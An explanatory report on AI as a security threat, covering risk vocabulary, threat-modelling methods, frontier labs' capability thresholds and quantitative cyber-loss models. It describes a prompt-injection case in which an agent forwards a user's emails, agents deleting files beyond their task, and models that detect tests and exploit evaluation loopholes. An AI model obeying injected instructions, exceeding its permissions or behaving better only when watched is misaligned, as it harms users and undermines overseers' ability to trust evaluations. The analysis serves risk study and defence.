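# AI Systems as Security Threats: Misuse, Unintended Harm and the Case That the Danger Is Overstated

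## What it means to call an AI system a security threat

Security researchers, governments and artificial intelligence (AI) companies call advanced AI a security threat in two main senses. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks or run frauds. The second is an unintended outcome, a harm that neither the system's developer nor its user wanted, as when a program with access to a company's files deletes the ones the company needed. Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. Increasingly, it is about agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps.

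Sceptics reply that many of the warnings exaggerate the danger, describe it vaguely or suit the companies that sell AI. Part of the disagreement is over the word "threat", which in ordinary speech covers several things that security practitioners distinguish.

### Threat, vulnerability, harm and risk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a common reference, the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, for federal agencies in 2012. NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit. Harm, or impact, is the damage that follows. Risk combines the size of that harm with its likelihood.

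Suppose a burglar with a crowbar is looking for an empty home on a street where one house has a back window that does not lock. The burglar is a threat actor, meaning a person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm. The window is a vulnerability, and the harm would be the loss of £6,000 in goods. The risk also depends on how likely the burglary is, which NIST splits into the chance that somebody tries and the chance that the attempt then does damage. If the burglar has a 1 in 20 chance of trying this house in the coming year and a 1 in 5 chance of getting in on that attempt, the chance of a burglary is 1 in 100 and the expected loss is £60 a year. (NIST prescribes no formula; multiplication is the simplest choice.) If an old pipe under the kitchen has a 1 in 20 chance of bursting in the same year and would do £8,000 of damage, the expected loss is £400. The pipe is the larger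 risk by a factor of more than six, even though it involves no threat actor.

In its risk lexicon, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) distinguishes an adversary, who may have only the intent to do harm, from a threat, which has both intent and capability. By this definition, a housebound neighbour with a grudge is an adversary but not a threat. Much of the argument about AI and crime depends on how many people already want to do serious harm and whether an AI system would give them the means.

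Usage varies, though. *Definitions*, a training page from the US disaster agency FEMA, uses a definition of threat from the same lexicon, and it is broad enough to include natural occurrences. NIST likewise counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters among the sources of threats, and notes that one event can have many possible sources. A server may go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake or a power cut. In this broader sense, an AI system that fails without being attacked is also a threat. Arnold and Toner (2021) used the word this way in the subtitle of *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, and argued that machine learning is fragile enough to fail unpredictably and cripple the systems around it. Most writing about AI risk now uses the broader sense, but the word suggests hostile intent, so readers may infer malice when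 an engineer means a defect.

### Tool, target and source of harm

AI can play three roles in a security problem: attacks can use AI, attacks can target AI systems, and AI design and implementation can fail. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made these distinctions in guidance from December 2023, which the GAO, Congress's audit office, summarises in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

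When AI is a tool, it helps an attacker target someone else, for example by writing a message that tricks an employee into giving up a password. When AI is the target, the attacker may steal the system, corrupt the data it learns from (data poisoning), or feed it inputs that exploit its blind spots (adversarial examples). For example, altering a few pixels in an image of a stop sign can make a self-driving car misread it, even though any human driver would still recognise it. When AI is the source of harm, its own defects cause the damage, even without an attacker.

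NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft open for comment until January 2026, likewise treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate tasks, and adds a third, using AI for defence. Defensive use matters to any estimate of danger because software that searches code for flaws can help people fix them as well as exploit them.

This report covers AI as a tool and as a source of harm. Protecting AI systems from attack is a separate field, relevant here mainly when an attacker takes over someone's system and uses it against its owner or others.

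### How researchers have divided the danger

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an influential early survey, covered only deliberate harm. It drew on a workshop held at Oxford the year before, and its 26 authors came from universities, policy institutes, a security company, a digital rights group and the AI developer OpenAI. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to undermine the security of people, groups or a society, and sorted it into threats to digital security (hacking, fraud), physical security (drones and other machines used as weapons) and political security (surveillance, propaganda).

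They expected AI to let more attackers carry out familiar attacks against more victims. They also expected it to make new attacks possible, such as imitating a particular person's voice, and to make the typical attack more effective, better aimed and harder to trace.

Their best worked example is phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to extract money or information. In ordinary phishing, the attacker sends the same message to many people and makes a profit even though very few respond. In spear phishing, the attacker picks one victim, studies that person's friends and colleagues, and writes a message that one of them might have sent. Spear phishing works better but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between quantity and quality. An AI system that does the research and writing cheaply weakens that trade-off. In terms of the burglary sum, the number of attempts goes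 up and the chance of success per attempt does not fall.

That argument is about how AI could threaten security, and Brundage and colleagues limited its scope. They considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, offered their scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts, and did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. They also excluded unintended harm, which they left to AI safety research, and the dangers that arise when well-meaning competitors pressure each other into taking less care.

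Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) started from those omissions in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. By then, people commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, where systems cause harm by behaving in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories consider only the last step in a causal chain, either the criminal who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which can be applied by asking whether the danger would shrink much if one person had acted differently. Misuse would be less likely if the criminal had weaker motives or less access, and accidents would be less likely if the engineer were more careful. A structural risk would stay about the same, because the incentives would push the next person to act the same way. For instance, if AI made it easier to find a rival's hidden nuclear missiles, a state that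 feared losing its deterrent might strike first in a crisis, even though no AI system had malfunctioned or been misused.

Their real-world example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident, but career pressure and market competition helped cause it. The structural category therefore describes a kind of cause rather than a set of events separate from the other two categories, and the same event can have both a structural cause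 and a culprit.

The most widely backed current scheme looks similar but draws its last line elsewhere. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of general-purpose AI as follows:

- Malicious use covers scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
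- Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour, such as false information or faulty code, and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- Systemic risks are those that result from widespread use across society, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

"Systemic" risk here differs from "structural" risk. Bengio and colleagues define the systemic category by the breadth of AI's adoption, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe focused on the pressures on those who build and deploy it. The 2026 report does discuss competitive pressure, but as an obstacle to managing risk. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so a large enough AI-assisted cyberattack could count as systemic risk under the Act but as malicious use in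 the report.

Other schemes divide the risks differently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to examine AI companies for intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, weak information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. Model theft thus falls into a separate category. All these later lists include misuse and unintended behaviour.

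### Where the categories overlap

Even those two stable categories overlap once AI systems act as agents. Suppose a woman asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and one of the pages it reads contains text, invisible to her, instructing any AI system to forward the user's recent emails to a certain address. The agent forwards them. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. It is misuse, because the person who planted the text deliberately used an AI system to cause harm. It is also an unintended outcome, because neither the developer nor the user wanted the emails sent. On CISA's list it is an attack targeting an AI system, but the attacker also uses that system as a tool. People who count incidents in good faith may therefore put this one in different categories and reach different totals.

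Harm caused by a careless user is also hard to classify. The owner of a small firm might ask an agent to delete old files and, to save time, give it an administrator's password to every system. The agent then deletes the customer database too. There is no attacker, but "accident" seems too mild a word because the owner was reckless. The developer may also have made such recklessness easy, perhaps to compete with a rival's more permissive product. Bengio and colleagues observe that agents also make it harder for a human to intervene before a failure does damage.

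In the forum thread *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or future), one participant placed negligent but unintended events between accident and misuse, and suggested that they might make up most of the danger. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, saw less of a problem with the word "accident", since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's reading is more practical, because "unintended" describes what people wanted and leaves open whether they were at fault.

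### Why intent matters

These schemes consider intent because it affects how well past events predict future ones. A burglar who meets a better lock on the front door may try the window, come back another night or move on to the house next door, whereas accidents don't adapt to defences. NIST calls this response threat shifting. It bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, and estimates the likelihood of other events from historical evidence and similar data. DHS adds that an analyst can reasonably estimate what a flood would do without flood defences, but that the same method is a poor guide for terrorism because it ignores how terrorists would respond to the missing defences. For AI, a record of few attacks is therefore weak reassurance if attackers have only just acquired the tools, and a record of many may be a poor guide to the next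 year if defenders have since closed the route. Past rates are more useful for failures that involve no attacker, which can be counted per thousand tasks for a given system doing a given kind of work. Those rates also become outdated when the developer replaces the model or users give it more authority.

AI also makes the distinction itself somewhat less clear. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Unlike a pipe, an AI system might therefore behave better when it is being inspected, so an evaluator cannot simply assume that a failure rate measured in the laboratory will hold in real use, even though nobody intended any harm.

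### The question in dispute

Listing threats is much easier than measuring risks. A presidential order of October 2023 gave US agencies 90 days to assess what AI might do to critical infrastructure such as power and water. All 17 of the resulting assessments identified uses of AI in their sectors, and most also described threats, vulnerabilities and possible impacts. But the Government Accountability Office found that only one addressed how likely the harms were, and none measured likelihood and magnitude together. The short deadline and incomplete official guidance partly explain this, but the combined measurement is also hard to make.

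The evidence that AI systems threaten security is uneven. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For others, especially those that depend on future abilities, it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They say this creates an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Few people on either side of the debate deny that criminals can use AI or that AI agents can go wrong. Sceptics can accept all of this and still think that the warnings describe more danger than the evidence supports.

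## How threat models of AI are built

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, against what, and with what result. A warning such as "AI will help criminals shut down hospitals" is hard to check because it leaves out which criminals would do this, how, and how much AI would help. Once these details are written down, a sceptic can dispute a particular step rather than the general tone.

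*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "threat model". In traditional cybersecurity, a threat model covers what could go wrong for a computer system and the people who depend on it. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, often use the term for the harm their own systems could do to others.

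### From a harm to a chain of steps

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual procedure for building threat models of cyberattacks. The report draws on discussions among members of the forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Analysts typically begin by listing the most severe harms they can think of. They interview specialists, hold workshops and look at past disasters such as the Morris worm, which disabled a large part of the early internet in 1988, and NotPetya, malicious software that did billions of dollars of damage in 2017. Starting from the worst cases makes developers less likely to overlook a catastrophe, but the resulting list of scenarios is a poor guide to which attacks are common.

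A threat model then specifies the threat actor's skill, money and motive. The forum's actors range from novices to "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for skilled, well-funded groups that often work for states. The same AI model may give a novice a new ability but save an expert only a few hours. Motive further narrows the range of plausible scenarios. A gang that lives on ransom payments wants victims who can still pay, so a scenario in which it destroys a power grid needs to include a reason for doing so.

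The analyst then writes out the attack chain, the ordered steps an attacker must complete. Ziosi and colleagues give a simplified example in which a moderately resourced group attacks small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, write the ransomware and compose convincing messages. Each step now takes less skill and time, so the group attacks and succeeds more often, and the businesses lose more money. A fuller chain would also include collecting the ransom, laundering it and avoiding arrest.

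Those later steps matter because AI may not help with the step that holds attackers back. The forum advises developers to identify bottlenecks, the steps that give attackers the most trouble, and ask whether a model would ease them. If a gang can already write good messages but struggles to turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash, a model that writes better messages adds little. Developers should compare the model with the next best tools, since a model that repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift.

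A threat model should also include existing defences, because an attack that works on an unpatched server in a small clinic may fail against a bank. The forum asks developers to state which vulnerabilities they have in mind and what tools and skills the attack would require. It also asks them to revise those assumptions as incident reports and evidence about real attackers come in.

Analysts should also state what observation would show their threat model to be wrong. The forum's list of components includes regular updates but not this step. Suppose a year passes with no AI-assisted attack of the predicted kind. Believers can say that safeguards worked or that attackers are still learning, and sceptics can say that the scenario was never realistic. If the analyst had predicted that gangs with access to the AI model would attack noticeably more victims within a year, the absence of that increase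 would count against the threat model.

### Borrowing the kill chain

AI developers borrowed the attack chain from cybersecurity. The defence company Lockheed Martin published its Cyber Kill Chain in 2011, adapting a military idea. It has seven stages: the attacker studies the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs software, sets up remote control and finally carries out the attack's goal. The chain was originally meant for defenders, who can stop an attack by breaking it at any stage.

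MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. It lists attackers' immediate aims, called tactics, such as moving from one machine to another inside a network. Under each tactic, it lists the techniques attackers have used to achieve it. A related MITRE catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems.

To adapt these tools to AI, an analyst estimates how much skill, time and money each stage requires of an attacker, first without AI and then with it. The catalogue breaks a vague question, such as whether a model can hack, into narrower ones, such as whether it can find stored passwords on a machine it has already entered. Developers can then match each narrow question to a test. The forum also suggests tabletop exercises, in which specialists talk through a simulated incident and look for places where AI would change the outcome.

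The borrowed tools have limits. A catalogue of past attacks omits methods nobody has tried. A kill chain describes one attack at a time, whereas AI might do most of its damage by increasing the number of attacks. The forum notes that an autonomous system could work around the clock against many targets at once. It leaves open how to define uplift when many novices each gain a little, rather than one group gaining the means for a single very large attack.

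### Whether anyone could, would gain from it, or does it

An attack chain can be perfectly coherent and still describe something that nobody does. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, deal with this by separating three questions about a system and a given misuse. (Goldstein worked at Georgetown University and Sastry at OpenAI.)

- **Plausibility** concerns whether the system can do the task at all, even once. Developers mostly investigate this by red-teaming, in which testers behave like hostile users.
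- **Performance** concerns how well the system does the task, how reliably and cheaply, and how much better than the alternatives, including an unaided human.
- **Observed use** concerns whether real people use the system this way. The evidence comes from companies' monitoring of accounts, from journalists and other investigators, and from databases of incidents.

A screenshot of a chatbot writing one fraudulent email is evidence only for the plausibility question. If a criminal could copy an equally good email from an old scam, the answer to the performance question may be no. Many warnings would be narrower if they specified which of the three questions their evidence addresses.

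The framework also shows why reassuring results can mislead. When testers fail to get a dangerous answer, the model may be unable to give one, or the testers may have used the wrong technique. Goldstein and Sastry mention a finding that models did better when the request began with "Take a deep breath", which nobody would have predicted from the models' design. Evidence from observed use is incomplete because competent criminals hide, so few reports of a misuse may mean that it is rare or that investigators are missing it.

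Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) puts more weight on circumstances, analysing each scenario as a combination of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. A model that can write working attack code poses a different danger on a closed research machine than as a public service with internet access. The danger also depends on whether the threat source is, for example, a bored teenager or a criminal group.

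The lab uses these combinations to set "red lines" for outcomes it considers intolerable and "yellow lines" for concrete scenarios that could contribute to them. A model below the yellow line goes into routine use with monitoring. A model beyond it needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one beyond the red line requires a halt to development, deployment or both. The lab covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception and self-replication, so the method covers more than human attackers. None of the 18 models it evaluated up to July 2025 crossed a red line, but those models are now well out of date. From test scores alone, the lab could not rule out that most models had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and it said that firmer claims would need more detailed threat modelling.

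### When there is no adversary

Most of these methods start from the attacker. The analyst uses the attacker's motive to work out which targets matter, and the attacker's skill to judge which steps are hard. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files has no criminal motive, so the analyst needs another starting point.

Engineers have older methods for anticipating failures. In failure mode and effects analysis, they divide a system into parts and work out how each could fail and what would happen if it did. In a hazard and operability study, they apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to the intended operation to find ways it could deviate. Ziosi and colleagues warn that general-purpose AI strains such methods, which engineers developed for bounded and predictable systems. Software can also cause an accident even when every component works as specified.

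System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a form of hazard analysis that treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are the conditions that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws a diagram showing which people and systems give commands to which others, and what information comes back. For example, an office manager instructs an AI agent, which sends commands to a file store. The file store returns a message, and the manager may or may not see a record of what happened.

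For each command, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. There are four kinds:

- giving a command that causes a hazard
- failing to give a command that the situation requires
- giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopping an action too soon or continuing it for too long

The last step is to explain how each could happen. Missing feedback is a common explanation. A controller, whether a person or a program, acts on its picture of the system, and if no feedback corrects that picture, sensible decisions become harmful. The analysis ends with constraints, such as a rule that the agent may not delete anything until a person has approved the list.

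STPA has its own weakness when applied to AI, because the diagram describes only one deployment. A developer whose customers connect a model to thousands of systems cannot draw them all. Each customer can draw its own system but knows less than the developer about how the model behaves. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list the dependencies or divide responsibility when one company's model runs inside another's product.

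### A fraud group and an office agent

Two invented cases show how the methods differ. In the first, criminals impersonate suppliers so that firms pay invoices into the wrong account. In the second, a firm uses an agent to sort incoming invoices. The agent only needs to move files within one folder, but the IT department has given it permission to change and delete anything on the shared drive.

| | Fraud group | Office agent |
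|---|---|---|
| Harm | A firm sends £40,000 to criminals | A firm loses signed contracts for good |
| Source | Six people with little money and no programming skill, who want cash | An agent whose permissions exceed its task; nobody wants the harm |
| Path | They pick firms, identify suppliers, write messages, persuade a clerk to change the bank details and move the money on | The agent finds two files with similar names, takes one for a duplicate and deletes it |
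| AI's contribution | Faster research and more convincing messages | A wrong judgement, which the spare permission turns into a loss |
| Existing defences | The clerk phones the supplier on a known number; the bank checks the account name | The firm keeps backups for 30 days |
| Weak point | A hurried clerk skips the call | The file store reports "success", and no person sees a list of deletions |
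| Evidence against the model | Groups that adopt AI steal no more than before, because they lack accounts to receive the money | Over thousands of logged tasks, the agent never deletes a file without an instruction, or staff always notice in time |

The remedies work differently because only the fraud group will adapt to them. If firms make the phone call compulsory, the group may imitate the supplier's voice or move on to firms that do not call. Removing the agent's permission to delete files prevents it from deleting a contract, but it might still destroy one by saving a different file over it, so the constraint should cover any action that destroys a contract.

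Prompt injection would merge the two cases: if the fraud group hid instructions in an invoice, the firm would need both analyses.

Deleting a file takes almost no ability, and the danger from the office agent comes from what it can access. Yet Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and pay less systematic attention to access, configuration and setting.

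### From scenarios to capability thresholds

AI companies mainly use threat models to set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. For version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind traced the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. It then defined each "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum abilities a model would need to follow such a path. Its evaluators test for those abilities, and a lower alert threshold flags models that may reach the level before the next full assessment. The April 2026 version added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant harms that weaker models might enable.

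The forum describes three other kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, which is the easiest to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood or severity of harm, but both are hard to estimate. An outcome threshold refers to a specific scenario, and someone has to write a realistic one. Capability thresholds are the most common for cyber risk, largely because they are a compromise between what developers can measure and what they want to know.

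Most companies' cyber thresholds describe some version of either a model that greatly helps people with little expertise or a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. The Frontier Model Forum's comparison of its members shows that the details vary, so a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Amazon's threshold concerns help for a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding. Microsoft's top level includes help that lets a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws. Meta defines its threshold by outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a corporate network with up-to-date software and good login protection.

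Several thresholds also leave a lot to judgement because they depend on uplift being "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The forum concedes that the industry has no agreed meaning for these words. The thresholds barely cover highly skilled groups, who may gain less from AI but can do the most harm with it.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the first to carry the present thresholds, tracks three areas of capability. At its "High" level for cybersecurity, a model removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-protected targets. At "Critical", a model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or can plan and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal. OpenAI (2026) published a separate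 document in May 2026 to match its practices to Californian and European law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The conclusion relied on internal tests and expert judgement. This is a weaker finding than that Astra has these capabilities, so the announcement does not prove that the model can do everything in the definition of "Critical". A company that acts on such a finding is treating uncertainty as a reason for caution.

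Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) partly covers access, since one of its "capability or usage" thresholds depends on where a system works as well as on how capable it is. That threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets and that have at least moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and by subterfuge. It concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, so it does not cover much smaller harms such as a firm losing contracts.

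That policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations on its own. Google DeepMind considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it judges how much risk a release would add. Both positions make sense for a single company, but Ziosi and colleagues worry that every developer could add little risk relative to its rivals while the total rises.

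Other industries set limits on the risk itself. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation guidance, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold contains no such figure. Producing one would mean estimating the probability of each step in the chain leading to harm, which is a separate and harder task.

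### What companies disclose

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must then gather information beyond the model itself, test the model, build a model of the risk and estimate it. The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, with the European Commission due to start enforcing them a year later.

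Companies' published commitments have been thin by comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

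Meta scored highest on risk modelling, with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta published threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wanted to prevent. xAI set out five steps by which AI might contribute to a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues considered the only actual risk model in any framework. No company published the probability or severity of its modelled scenarios. Every company scored 10% or less on using red-teaming results to update its risk models, and on having a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed.

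These scores need some care. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped to write one of the 12 frameworks (G42's), and they describe their standard as aspirational. They scored what companies promise in one type of document, so a company that models risks thoroughly in private could do badly. A company could also score well and then ignore its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report that its framework had led readers to expect. Anthropic's scores refer to version 2.2 of its policy. The current version directly addresses part of the criticism by requiring Risk Reports that explain how capabilities, threat models and protections fit together. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but observes that the reports still largely depend on what the company says about itself.

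If a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold but does not publish the causal pathway behind that threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger depends on one doubtful step. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to judge the warning, whether sceptical or worried. Cohere, itself a developer, left autonomous self-replication out of its framework on the ground that studies of it often lack clear threat models. Sceptics make the same complaint, and publishing the pathway would be the obvious way to answer it.

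The developer also chooses the scenarios. Goldstein and Sastry point out that employees who believe their company wants to ship a product have an incentive to play down risks or avoid testing for new ones. Outside testers have different expertise and less loyalty to the company, but they may have to sign confidentiality agreements. A company might also benefit from dramatic scenarios that make its product look powerful. The method doesn't prevent either bias, but a written list of rejected scenarios, with reasons, would make both easier to spot.

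Validation means checking a threat model against the world, and Ziosi and colleagues found no settled way to do it. Incident databases over-represent events that attract publicity, laboratory tests may not predict behaviour in real workplaces, and the worst scenarios have no precedent. General standards for risk assessment call for independent review, but experts have not agreed how much access reviewers of AI systems should have or what they should publish. Two competent teams could build different models of the same danger, with no accepted procedure for choosing between them.

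Developers reasonably object to demands for openness on the grounds that details can help attackers. A document that identifies the hardest step in making a weapon, and explains how AI gets past it, is close to a set of instructions. The argument is strongest in biology, where a single success could be disastrous, but it does not justify withholding everything. Security companies have published kill chains and catalogues of techniques for years because defenders need them, and xAI's five steps outline a path without the technical content. Companies could publish the type of attacker, their assumptions and the evidence that would change their minds, and show the rest to reviewers under controlled access. Anthropic's redactions also cover its training methods and the identity of organisations it works with, which may be legitimate secrets but are not attack instructions. The case for secrecy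 is weaker still for unintended outcomes. A map of one firm's live permissions would be useful to a thief, but a general account of how invoice agents come to delete contracts would mostly help other firms see which permissions to remove.

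## Putting probabilities and costs on the scenarios

An attack chain shows how a harm could happen, but not how often. To quantify the risk, an analyst has to estimate how often people try, how often they succeed and what each success costs. Cyber insurers already push for such estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called FAIR, which breaks cyber risk into measurable factors and expresses it as an expected loss in dollars per year. Researchers have only recently tried to do the same for the risk that AI adds.

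### The expected-loss formula

For deliberate attacks, the basic formula is:

Expected yearly loss = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

An attack's probability of success is the product of the success probabilities of every step in the attack chain. "Expected" means the average over many possible years, which may differ greatly from a typical year.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 50 criminal groups each attack 10 firms a year. Each attempt has a 0.5 chance of getting into the network, then a 0.4 chance of reaching the valuable files, then a 0.5 chance of locking them, so one in 10 succeeds on average. If each success costs the victim $1 million, the 500 attempts produce 50 successes and a loss of $50 million. Now suppose AI saves the groups enough time for 15 attempts each and raises their chance of getting in to 0.8. If nothing else changes,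 120 of the 750 attempts succeed and the loss rises to $120 million.

| | Attempts per group | Chance of getting in | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 0.5 | $50 million |
| More attempts only | 15 | 0.5 | $75 million |
| Easier entry only | 10 | 0.8 | $80 million |
| Both | 15 | 0.8 | $120 million |

Easier entry increases the loss slightly more than the extra attempts do, multiplying it by 1.6 rather than 1.5. Together they add $70 million, more than the $55 million sum of their separate effects, because easier entry also applies to the extra attempts.

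The formula also shows which factors AI could increase most. A probability cannot exceed 1, so AI can only slightly improve a step that already works nine times in ten. The number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage have no such limit.

### Nine attacks and two benchmarks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, the organisation whose researchers scored companies' safety frameworks. The attacks range in sophistication from an amateur diverting an invoice payment, to gangs stealing data, knocking websites offline or locking files for ransom, to state hackers sabotaging electricity companies or stealing weapon designs. The team left out attacks where they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so the nine are not a fair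 sample of cybercrime.

For each attack, they first estimated the yearly loss without AI, using data from police, government agencies and security companies. Their published example concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people who break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in web applications. They assumed 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang and a 6.4% chance of success, which gives 128 successful attacks a year. At about $0.8 million per attack, the yearly loss comes to $102 million.

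About four-fifths of that damage is the victim's recovery cost, which they put at $650,000. The ransom adds an average of $165,000, because they assumed that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. As a check, they calculated that the gangs would earn about $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible. Across all similar criminals, ransoms would come to roughly $600 million a year, compared with a recorded worldwide total of $813 million in 2024. These comparisons support the ransom figures but do not test the recovery cost.

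The model measures AI ability by scores on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. For each input, the team asked a conditional question, such as how likely the gang would be to get into a network if a particular task were the hardest its AI could reliably solve. The answers link benchmark scores to dollars, so the team can also estimate the effect of AI models that do not exist yet.

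Some of these links are weak. The team used Cybench scores to estimate how much ransom a gang would extract, even though neither benchmark tests persuasion. The team acknowledged that the scores and the ransom amount are probably not closely related.

They also had to improvise a way to convert a real model's results into a single "hardest task". Their best BountyBench result came from a model that solved five of 47 flaw-finding tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. They added up these ranks to get 113, which is enough to cover the combined ranks of tasks 1 to 14 but not task 15, so they treated the model as able to solve the first 14 tasks and nothing harder.

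### Human and simulated experts

No data connect benchmark scores to criminals' success rates, so the team had to rely on judgement. They used a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, see each other's reasons and then revise. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Asking for these separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. Between the two rounds, forecasters with strong track records led a discussion.

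In discussion, the experts identified obstacles that a benchmark would not measure. Some thought that AI would not create many new ransomware gangs because the main barrier is joining a criminal network. LockBit, one such network, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected AI to save existing gangs a lot of technical work, but wondered whether the gangs would want to attract more police attention.

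The human panel covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario, because its ten inputs and five levels of AI ability required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the team prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and had one human expert check for implausible answers. Eight of the nine results therefore depend on the model's guesses about how much AI helps criminals.

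### The results and their ranges

The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input from the experts' ranges and multiplies them, giving a spread of possible losses. They compared a world without AI, one where attackers have the best AI of October 2025 (now well out of date), and one where attackers have a hypothetical model that solves every task in both benchmarks.

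With the 2025 models, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, proportionally most for phishing by amateurs. With the hypothetical model, losses were considerably higher still. No single input explained the increases across all scenarios, although the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor.

Expected losses fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The estimates without AI had long tails of very high values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. This lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same, so part of the apparent fall may have nothing to do with AI.

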